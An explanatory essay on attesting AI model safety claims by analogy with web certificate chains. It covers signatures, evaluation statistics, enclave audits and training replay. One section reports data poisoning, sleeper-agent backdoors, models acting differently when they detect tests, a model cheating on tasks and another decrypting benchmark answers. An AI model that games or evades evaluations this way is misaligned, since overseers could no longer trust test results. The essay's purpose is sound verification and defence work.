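# Attesting safety properties along the chain from base model to fine-tuner to deployer

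## How web certificates work and how models pass from developer to deployer

An attestation is a signed statement that a named artifact, such as a file or a cryptographic key, has a stated origin or property. A web certificate is an attestation that binds a site's domain name to the key that secures its connections. AI developers make broader claims about how they trained a model and how it scored on safety tests, and other companies build on the model without having seen any of the training or testing. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) look to the web's certificate system for ways to check some claims about models.

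### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, called a digest or hash. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing one letter almost certainly produces a different one. The US standards institute NIST calls its hash algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given digest, or two different messages that produce the same one. Its digests are 160 to 512 bits long, so a line of text can identify a file of many gigabytes. Anyone who has the right digest can download the file from a stranger, hash it and check that the two digests match.

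A digest does not show who made a file, so the maker needs to add a digital signature. This requires a pair of keys, a private one that the maker keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The signer hashes the message and feeds the digest and the private key into a signing algorithm, which outputs the signature. The verifier hashes the message with the same function, then checks the signature against that digest and the signer's public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it, since the signer cannot easily deny making it later.

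All of this depends on the owner keeping the private key secret, because anyone who steals a copy can make signatures indistinguishable from the owner's. Even a genuine signature shows only who signed which bytes, not whether what they signed is true.

Someone who receives a public key labelled with a bank's name needs a reason to believe that the bank, and not an impostor, holds the matching private key. The standard solution is a certificate. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines its format. A certificate contains the names of its subject and issuer, the subject's public key, a serial number, a start date and an end date, and usually some extensions. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that signs certificates, signs all of these contents. A website's domain names go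 into one of the extensions, and the CA has to verify each one. Anyone with the CA's public key can check the signature and the dates, so it doesn't matter how the certificate travels or who stores it.

### One browser connection

A person visits a website whose owner got a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that belongs to the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Before any page loads, the browser and the site's server complete a handshake. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets the current rules for the handshake. TLS is the protocol behind "https" addresses.

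The browser opens with a message that contains a fresh random number and, normally, its half of a key exchange. The server replies with the other half, and both sides can now compute the same secret keys. The server then sends its certificate, followed by a signature over the entire handshake so far, made with the private key that matches the certificate. The signature is needed because anyone can copy the certificate, but only the holder of the private key can sign the handshake. An attacker cannot reuse an old signature either, because the signed handshake includes the browser's new random number. A final message ties the server's identity to the keys the two sides agreed on.

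The browser now has proof that the server holds the private key for this certificate. It still needs a reason to accept the certificate. Browsers come with the public keys of a limited number of CAs, and the one that signed this certificate isn't among them. As of November 2026, the default chain for one common type of Let's Encrypt certificate looks like this, with each arrow pointing from a signer to what it signed:

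site's certificate ← YR1 ← Root YR ← ISRG Root X1

Each name to the right of an arrow stands for a CA, which Let's Encrypt describes as just a key and a name. ISRG Root X1 is the root, which the browser already has. YR1 is an intermediate, a CA whose authority comes from another CA's signature. Root YR is also an intermediate in this chain, despite its name. ISRG generated it in September 2025, and browser makers had not yet added it to their lists, so ISRG Root X1 signed a certificate for it. The server sends the intermediate certificates along with its own so that the browser doesn't have to fetch them.

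Let's Encrypt uses intermediates for everyday signing so that it can keep its root keys offline. An attacker who breaks into the machines that issue certificates may get an intermediate's key, but not the root's.

The browser's next job is path validation. Cooper and colleagues number the certificates in a path from 1 to *n*, starting just below the root, and set four basic conditions:

- the root, which they call the trust anchor, issued certificate 1;
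- for every *x* from 1 to *n* − 1, the subject of certificate *x* is the issuer of certificate *x* + 1;
- certificate *n* is the one in question, here the site's own;
- every certificate in the path was valid at the time of the check.

In the example, *n* is 3. The browser starts with the public key of ISRG Root X1 and uses it to check the signature on Root YR's certificate. If that passes, the browser uses the public key in that certificate to check the signature on YR1's certificate, then uses YR1's key to check the signature on the site's certificate. At each step it also checks that the issuer's name is the one it expects and that the certificate is within its validity dates, and it should check that the issuer has not revoked the certificate (withdrawn it early). Finally, it compares the domain name the visitor asked for with the names in the site's certificate. If any check fails, the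 path is invalid.

### How authority passes down the chain

When a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate for another CA, it passes on the power to sign certificates, and it can limit that power. The first control is a yes-or-no flag in each certificate. Unless the flag marks the subject as a CA, browsers must not use the key in that certificate to verify other certificates. Without this rule, the owner of any small website with a valid certificate could sign a certificate for a bank, and browsers would accept it.

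A CA's certificate can also include a path length, the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow it in the chain. If the path length is zero, the CA can sign certificates for websites but cannot create working intermediates. If the certificate has no path length, it imposes no limit.

Name constraints restrict which names may appear in certificates further down the chain. If an intermediate's certificate permits only host.example.com, a certificate below it for www.host.example.com passes, but one for host1.example.com fails. An issuer can also exclude names, and an exclusion overrides a permission. Issuers must mark name constraints as "critical", which means that software that doesn't support them must reject the certificate rather than ignore the limit.

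But name constraints are optional. A 1993 scheme for secure email allowed each CA to sign only for names beneath its own in a single worldwide hierarchy. Cooper and colleagues replaced that rule with the optional constraints. A CA without them can sign for any domain on the web, so a break-in at one authority, such as the one at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011, can endanger sites that never dealt with it.

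Cryptography alone cannot establish trust in the certificate at the top of the chain. ISRG Root X1 signed its own certificate, and that signature shows only that the holder of the key made it. Cooper and colleagues treat the choice of trust anchor as a matter of policy, and the browser must receive the root's key by a trustworthy route outside the protocol. In practice, a root program at the browser or operating-system maker decides which certificate authorities the maker's software trusts.

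Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a CA applies to join Chrome's list and must keep meeting Google's requirements. The CA's owner is also responsible for the intermediates beneath its root, including any that another organisation operates. Google can remove a root, or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts, at its discretion. Google is also phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Let's Encrypt generated ISRG Root X1 in June 2015, so it gives June 2030 as the approximate end of that root's life.

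In this connection, the subject is the website, identified by its domain name, and the issuer is Let's Encrypt. The relying party, meaning whoever acts on the attestation, is the browser on behalf of its user. The root program has already decided which roots the browser accepts. An intermediate is the subject of one certificate and the issuer of the next.

### From base model to deployed model

An AI model is, for most practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model does what its developer wants. Suppose a developer trains a language model with seven billion weights on a large amount of text, trains it further to refuse dangerous requests, and publishes the file, which takes up about 15 gigabytes at the usual precision. An insurance software firm, the fine-tuner, downloads this base model and trains it on several thousand past claims. A volunteer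 then makes a compressed copy of the firm's version, small enough to run on a laptop. An insurer, the deployer, downloads the compressed copy and puts it into service for its customers. The insurer may never have dealt with the developer, and the model has been changed twice since the developer's safety training.

This pattern is largely due to cost. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, so organisations that can't afford to train a large model can still produce a specialised one. There are several ways to adapt a model, and each produces what is called a derived model.

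Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, and it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of it. The fine-tuner leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. For a matrix of weights *W*, the adapter consists of two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

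If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning its thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, holds only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. Fine-tuners often publish the adapter by itself, as a small file that can't be used without the base model.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. The volunteer did this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's ancestry, uses a 4.4-gigabyte quantized copy of a seven-billion-weight model.

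Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, without any further training. The mainstream methods all come close to a weighted average, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. For two parents that means

*W* = α₁*W*₁ + α₂*W*₂, with α₁ + α₂ = 1,

and the person doing the merging can pick different proportions for different layers.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can pick up much of the teacher's behaviour without reusing any of its weights, and the student's developer needs access only to the teacher's outputs.

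Full fine-tuning, quantization and merging all write a new weights file, which has a new hash. If the developer signed the original, that signature will not verify on the insurance firm's version or on the volunteer's copy of it. Publishing an adapter separately leaves the base file unchanged, so its signature still verifies, but the deployer runs the base file and the adapter together.

### Open weights and hosted fine-tuning

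The insurer's chain was possible because the developer released the weights. Most such releases go through a hub, a site that hosts models for download. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, by Bin Adil and Aamir's count. A repository may hold only an adapter or a quantized copy, so far fewer than 2.9 million models were trained from scratch.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the recorded family ties among the 1.86 million models listed on Hugging Face at the time of their study. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants across a tree of five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Merges complicate such trees because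 a merged model has more than one parent.

Laufer and colleagues could map only the links between models that uploaders had declared. Hugging Face provides a field for the name of the base model, but uploaders may leave it blank and nobody checks what they enter. Publishers also write the model card, which describes a model's uses, test results and risks. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that readers have to take the card at face value because nothing stops a publisher from lying in it.

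Other developers keep their weights on their own servers, and customers reach the model through a chatbot or an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Some of these developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads training examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer receives a name for calling the adapted model but no file to hash, quantize or merge. The developer can inspect the training examples, test the adapted model and switch it off. A developer that has released its weights can do none of this with a private copy on someone else's machine, and usually cannot tell that the copy exists.

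For models, most certificate roles have more than one candidate, and one company could hold several roles. For instance, a developer that signs claims about its own model is both the issuer of those claims and the maker of the model.

| Role | On the web | Candidates for models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A website, under its domain name and key | A set of weights, an adapter, or a hosted model known only by name |
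| Issuer | A certificate authority | The developer, an outside evaluator, a hub, or a hardware vendor |
| Intermediate | A CA under another CA's signature, such as YR1 | A fine-tuner that signs claims about its derived model |
| Relying party | The browser, for its user | A fine-tuner or a deployer |
| Root program | A body such as the Chrome Root Program | A hub, a regulator, or a deployer with its own list of accepted issuers |

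## What a claim about a model can say

A signature is only as useful as the statement it covers, and a developer can sign very different statements about the same file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts these statements into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim names the process and the inputs that produced the model. A property claim attributes some property to the model, such as a benchmark score. All three end with "as attested by identity A", so a reader knows who is making the claim.

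Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model called Heron. Larkfield trained Heron on web text and then on dangerous requests paired with refusals, and finally tested it on 500 dangerous prompts. Larkfield could sign one claim of each kind.

| Kind | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Heron has the digest 7c1e…a94, as attested by Larkfield | The model Larkfield trained has a different digest, perhaps because an employee swapped a file before signing |
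| Provenance | Heron came from training on web text W and then on refusal examples R, as attested by Larkfield | Larkfield used another dataset that it left out, or skipped the refusal training |
| Property | Heron refused all 500 prompts in test T, as attested by Larkfield | Heron answered one of them, or Larkfield tested a different version |

If someone tampers with the files after Larkfield signs them, the altered files fail the check, but the integrity claim is still true. Tampering before the signature is harder to catch, so the coalition wants developers to sign as early as possible, ideally as soon as training ends.

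### Why a signature is not evidence of truth

The limits of all three claims follow from a short argument:

1. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact statement, and that nobody has altered it since.
2. The signing algorithm accepts any string of bytes, so the key holder can sign a false statement as easily as a true one.
3. A valid signature therefore does not show that the statement is true.
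4. Anyone who wants to know whether it is true needs something else: evidence for the statement, or a reason to think the issuer is honest and competent on this subject.

So the value of an attestation comes from the evidence and the issuer behind it. In the coalition's procedure, consumers first decide whether they trust the signer, and a valid signature then assures them that the statement came from that signer. The coalition writes that if the signature is valid, consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation", but this applies only to consumers who already trust the signer.

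Signing gives an issuer some reason to be truthful. Larkfield can't easily disown a claim it has signed, and the coalition expects consumers to trust a signer less after a false claim. But this only deters false claims if someone can discover them, and people might never notice that a dataset is missing from a provenance claim.

A signature is also stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Larkfield decides which files count as Heron, so its signature on the digest is nearly conclusive evidence that the files are Heron, unless someone stole the key or tampered with the files before they were signed. Larkfield also knows what it trained Heron on, though it may have reasons to hide some of it, such as a copyright lawsuit. But if Larkfield signs a claim that Heron is safe, it may be sincere and still wrong, because it may not know whether Heron is safe.

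The coalition describes signing as a trusted channel for claims about safety, security and bias, such as a test score above some threshold. An appendix to the same paper puts safety, fairness and bias detection outside the coalition's scope. The two positions are compatible because the coalition is concerned with delivering a claim intact and leaves its content to others. It also warns that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, and that developers must test separately. A buyer who sees a signed safety score in a standard format could easily assume that somebody had vetted the score.

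### Control of a domain and safety of a model

An ordinary web certificate attests only that the applicant controls a domain name, and the certificate authority can test this before it signs. In the most common method described in Let's Encrypt's *Challenge Types*, the authority gives the applicant a token, the applicant puts a file containing it at a set address on the website, and the authority fetches the file. Someone who doesn't control the site normally can't put the file there, so passing the challenge is very good evidence of control.

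Attackers have still fooled checks like this one. Networks tell each other where to send traffic, and an attacker who announces a false route can divert the authority's request to the wrong server, which then gives the right answer. Attackers had obtained malicious certificates this way, so the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's rule-making body, proposed in *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) that authorities be required to repeat the check from several places on the internet, because a local diversion is unlikely to fool all of them. No member voted against it. The members could agree on this fix because they already shared a definition of a correct answer to the challenge.

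A claim about a model can describe a process, an event or a disposition. "Safety-trained" describes a process, something Larkfield did to Heron. "Refused all 500 prompts in test T" describes an event on a particular day, which a witness could have confirmed. "Safe" describes a disposition, which is how Heron would behave across all the requests it might receive, including those nobody has tried. A fragile glass may never break, even if someone drops it. Similarly, a model can pass a safety test without being safe. The token challenge is different because an applicant can hardly pass it without controlling the site.

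### What 500 clean answers show

A test can still support a conclusion about a disposition, and statistics gives the limits. Suppose Heron gives dangerous help on some fraction *p* of a large population of prompts, and Larkfield draws 500 of them independently and at random. The chance that Heron gets through all 500 without a failure is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

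(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

If Heron's true failure rate were above 0.6%, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation of this bound. For a widely used model, 0.6% is a lot, because a million requests of this kind could produce about 6,000 failures and still be consistent with Larkfield's perfect score. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, Larkfield would need a clean run of about 30,000 prompts.

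Even the 0.6% bound depends on conditions that the signed sentence leaves out. The prompts have to be independent. If Larkfield wrote 20 dangerous requests and reworded each one 25 times, the test may provide little more evidence than 20 prompts would, and the bound for 20 clean answers is about 14%. Larkfield also has to report every run. A model with a failure rate of 0.6% gets a clean result about one time in 20, so a developer that runs 20 such tests with fresh prompts has roughly a 64% chance of at least one perfect score. The developer could truthfully sign that result and leave out the others.

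The bound also covers only prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Someone hunting for a wording that gets past Heron's refusals isn't drawing at random from Larkfield's population, so Larkfield can't use the 0.6% to predict whether that person will succeed.

### Extended validation certificates

On the web, an extended validation (EV) certificate attests the legal identity of the company behind a website, as well as control of the domain. Companies paid extra for one and went through days or weeks of checks. In return, most major browsers showed the company's legal name beside the web address. A customer who landed on a perfect copy of a bank's website was supposed to notice that the bank's name was missing.

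Under the CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, in effect since August 2026, Extended Validation (EV) certificates concern a company's identity, not its behaviour. They give no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is "safe" to do business with.

But even the identity could mislead. In December 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll demonstrated an EV certificate for "Stripe, Inc". The payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and Carroll had registered a company with the same name in Kentucky. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes his account that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour of his time. The certificate authority Comodo issued the certificate about 48 hours after he set up the company. Apple's Safari browser hid the web address and displayed "Stripe, Inc" in its place (Willison, 2017), so an attacker wouldn't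 even have needed a convincing domain name.

Everything in Carroll's certificate was true. He controlled the domain, and his company existed under that name. Comodo still revoked the certificate in March 2018. *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, published under the firm's later name, Sectigo, cites a rule against misleading certificates. In *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, the security researcher Scott Helme objected that Comodo had issued the certificate properly, since nobody guarantees that company names are unique worldwide. Both sides had a point, because a certificate can be accurate and still mislead people. CyberScoop reported that Carroll considered any method that ends with showing users a legal entity "fatally flawed".

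Hardly anyone used the EV indicator. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, switched it off for 1% of users of Chrome's standard release for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still had it, with millions of browsers in each group. Both groups submitted forms on 43.5% of their visits to pages with EV certificates and were equally willing to let Chrome fill in their credit card details. People without the indicator did click less often on the part of the address bar where it had been. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits.

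Thompson and colleagues also surveyed about 1,240 people in the US and UK, using screenshots of login pages for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some versions showed the wrong country beside the company's name, as in Carroll's trick. At most 8% of Americans and 5% of Britons in any version noticed something odd about the country, and respondents' comfort with logging in did not differ significantly between versions. The field experiment covered only imitations that were perfect apart from the certificate, so a missing name might still help someone who already doubted a web address.

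Browser makers acted on this evidence. Chrome's security team concluded that the indicator did not "protect users as intended" and moved it into a menu behind the lock icon in version 77, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Hofmann (2019) announced the same change for Firefox that August in *Intent to Ship*, pointing out that nobody had fixed the name collisions in the 18 months since their discovery. According to Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019), one of the biggest drawbacks was that users had to notice when the indicator was absent. Authorities still issue EV certificates, but these browsers no longer give them a special place in the address bar.

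A "safety-tested" badge on a model hub could fail in the same way if people had to notice when it was missing. Deployers can do better by following the coalition's advice to write their requirements into a deployment policy and check each model's claims against it. Software can then prevent any model that falls short from loading.

Software can't fix a claim about the wrong fact, though. Carroll's certificate showed that a company called "Stripe, Inc" existed, but customers wanted to know whether they had reached the Stripe they knew. Similarly, deployers want to know whether a model will be safe with their own customers, and a score on somebody else's test doesn't show that. Tests, like companies, can also share a name. Two developers may both report results on "the refusal test" after using different prompts, so a careful property claim would include digests of both the test and the model.

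### True claims about unsafe models

Suppose an attacker has planted pages in Larkfield's web text so that a certain phrase switches off Heron's refusals. This is data poisoning, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing how easily an attacker can do it. All three of Larkfield's claims are still true. The digest matches, Larkfield did train on W and R, and Heron did refuse all 500 prompts, because none contained the phrase.

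Stronger proof of the training process would not help. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a prototype that uses a security chip to tie a fine-tuned model to the exact code and data that went into it. At one point they write that a verifier could attest that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later concede that the project does not yet detect poisoned data. The concession is right, because a record of which dataset was used does not show what a model learns from it. The provenance claim becomes useful if somebody later discovers the planted pages, because it identifies the models trained on them.

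A model can also go through safety training and remain unsafe. Aguirre and Millet mention an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well during evaluation and badly afterwards. The bad behaviour persisted through safety training, yet a signed statement that the model had undergone safety training would have been true. "Safety-trained" describes what the developer did, but buyers tend to think it describes the result.

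The most troublesome case for property claims is a model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) points out that if a model is more careful when it detects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in use. If Heron can tell test prompts from real ones, a clean run on the 500 prompts limits only its failure rate on tests, and 50,000 more test prompts would only tighten that limit.

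There is recent evidence that this happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat on its task. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and the post calls its findings very tentative.

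Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic's investigators found that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

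A true score may make a model look safer or less safe than it is in real use, and the signature doesn't show which. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, with a correct purpose and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions. This may fit with the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line there also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Other findings are also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to act differently in tests, and another in which Knecht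 and colleagues found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

A model's ability score can also mislead if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some runs of a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A signed claim about the resulting score could be accurate and still give the wrong idea of how well the model searches.

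All of this also applies to open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 of them, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This matters to fine-tuners because many of the strongest models they can download are Chinese.

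*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said that it was being tested. An issuer that does make a claim can limit it to what happened in the test. It can sign a claim that a model with a given digest refused all 500 prompts of a given test, and add how many runs it made, how it chose the prompts and how often the model mentioned being tested. To claim anything about behaviour in real use, the issuer needs observations from real use. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between its models' behaviour in tests and in real use, which it can do because it runs the models itself.

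## Evidence that a claim about training or testing is true

Suppose Larkfield signs the narrow claim that a model with Heron's digest refused all 500 prompts in a test. A fine-tuner still has only Larkfield's word for it. If the weights and the test are both public, the fine-tuner can run the test again, probably for less than a dollar. But many developers keep their weights secret, and auditors may want to keep their tests secret too, because a developer that has seen the prompts can train its model to pass. Claims about training are harder to check. Two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, so, as Aguirre and Millet point out, an auditor can't be sure that given weights came from given inputs.

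Researchers have developed three kinds of evidence that a claim about training or testing is true. A processor can sign a record of the program it ran, an auditor can rerun randomly chosen parts of the training, or the developer can produce a mathematical proof that it did a computation correctly.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's owner doesn't have, so the owner can't read the contents or change them unnoticed. It also offers remote attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains as follows. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software being loaded and signs the measurement, which is essentially a hash. The signature chains back to the manufacturer's root key. A remote party can check the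 measurement and signature before sending the enclave any data.

The chain works much like a browser's certificate chain. The relying party starts from a root key it already accepts, and the chip manufacturer is an issuer, like a certificate authority. The manufacturer, which has never seen the model or the test, attests only that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses enclaves to run a secret test on a secret model. Its protocol has three stages when applied to Heron.

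The preparation stage is optional and shrinks the model for enclaves that are too small to hold it at full size. An enclave starts from a public software image and generates a new key pair. The hardware signs a statement containing the image's hash and the public key. Larkfield checks that the hash belongs to an image it trusts, then encrypts Heron so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The enclave quantizes Heron, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the larger one.

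For the audit, a new enclave starts and identifies itself in the same way. Larkfield sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secret. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the measurements. It then issues a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without being noticed.

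At the inference stage, the customer connects to an enclave that has fetched the audit statement from the log. Larkfield loads its model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the audit statement. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer and a signed statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer. Without this stage, a developer that hosts its own model could have one version audited and serve another. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can also take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

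The protocol also makes it harder to run many tests and report only the best result. The auditor has to send the test to every new enclave, so the auditor knows how many audits it has taken part in. This doesn't help if Larkfield acts as its own auditor.

The preparation stage is less convincing because it shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues still propose that a developer could audit the quantized model and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much quantization changes the behaviour in question, which the enclave's signature does not show.

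### The price of an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quantized to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. They also ran the quantized model on an ordinary processor (CPU) with the same number of cores as the enclave, and the 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models.

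| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers, knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's conclusion gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the paper's table shows that 21.7 is the ordinary CPU's cost relative to the GPU.

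The gap comes mainly from the enclave's lack of a GPU. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary CPU, and it cost twice as much per hour mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to bring the overhead down to about five times.

Even at these prices, a small audit is cheap but slow. If each of Heron's 500 prompts and its answer totaled 200 tokens, the audit would cost $5.80 and take about 15 hours. Larkfield would need a clean run of 30,000 prompts for a bound of 0.01%. That would cost about $350 and take 38 days on one machine, although Larkfield could split the run among many machines.

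Enclaves with GPUs now exist. *PAL*M* (2026) attests properties of large models on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system that extends the protection to several GPUs and the links between them. This removes one of the limits that Schnabl and colleagues ran into, but it adds an issuer, since the relying party now has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA. *PAL*M* also assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware, which is a strong assumption if the developer owns the building where the hardware is kept.

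In the Nitro prototype, Amazon supplied the enclave technology and owned the machines. The audit therefore protected the developer and the auditor from each other, but both had to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each relying party can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off but leaks more likely, because a single broken enclave could expose the weights and the test.

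Research teams showed in 2025 that attackers can extract the secrets used to sign attestations from some server processors, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed it again. Someone with a vendor-certified signing key could attest a perfect score on a test that never ran, and the signature would verify. A stolen certificate authority key does similar damage, but here the developer, who has the most to gain from a false score, may also have the hardware in its own data centre.

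Hardware can also supply evidence about training. Aguirre and Millet describe a prototype, AICert, from the startup Mithril Security. The company's *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI* explains that AICert relies on secure hardware such as Trusted Platform Modules, small chips that record what software a computer loads. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet presents it as a response to PoisonGPT, the company's demonstration of how someone could tamper with a model.

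A tool like Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) avoids repeating any of the training, but the trainer has to use it from the start, so it can't produce evidence about a model that already exists. Mithril Security leaves others to inspect the training code and data, as well as AICert itself, from the operating system up. The project seems to have stalled. Its public code had gone almost a year without a change when a directory of open-source projects last checked it in May 2025.

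### Replaying part of the training

Training is a long series of steps, each of which computes the model's next state from its current state and a batch of examples. An auditor who has the state before a step, the batch and the right software can therefore repeat that step and compare results. Jia and colleagues built on this in 2021 with proof-of-learning, in which the trainer records its batches and intermediate states and a verifier replays some of the steps.

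Rounding complicates verification. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different hardware may use a different order. If a verifier accepted small differences, a dishonest trainer could make many small changes that add up. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Fang and colleagues for this attack and requires every bit to match.

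Their four-stage system is for a client that pays someone else to fine-tune a model, as the insurance software firm might.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the client and the provider fix the base model, the settings and the dataset. At every step, the provider hashes a record of the states before and after, the batch and some measurements, and links it to the previous record. Every few steps it also saves a checkpoint. This has to include the optimizer's running averages, the random number generator and the position in the dataset, because the next step depends on all of them as well as on the weights.
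2. **Seal.** When training ends, the provider hands over a short seal that covers all the records in order. It can't change any of them afterwards without changing the seal.
3. **Challenge.** Only now does a random draw determine which steps the auditor will check. A provider that knew the answer earlier could do those steps honestly and cheat on the others.
4. **Recompute.** For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, replays the training up to that step and compares the results with the sealed records.

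The chance of catching a cheat follows from counting. Suppose the run has *N* steps, *k* of them are bad, and the auditor checks *s* steps at random. Then

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every bad step. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor catches one bad step 5.00% of the time, five bad steps 22.83% of the time and ten bad steps 40.85% of the time. A provider that tampers with a single step would therefore escape 19 times out of 20. To have a 90% chance of hitting at least one of five bad steps, the auditor would have to check 74 of the 200.

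The formula understates what replay can catch because it counts only the steps chosen for checking, while the auditor also recomputes the steps between the checkpoint and each chosen step. In one set of 200-step runs with a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks would have covered at least one of five skipped updates 55% of the time.

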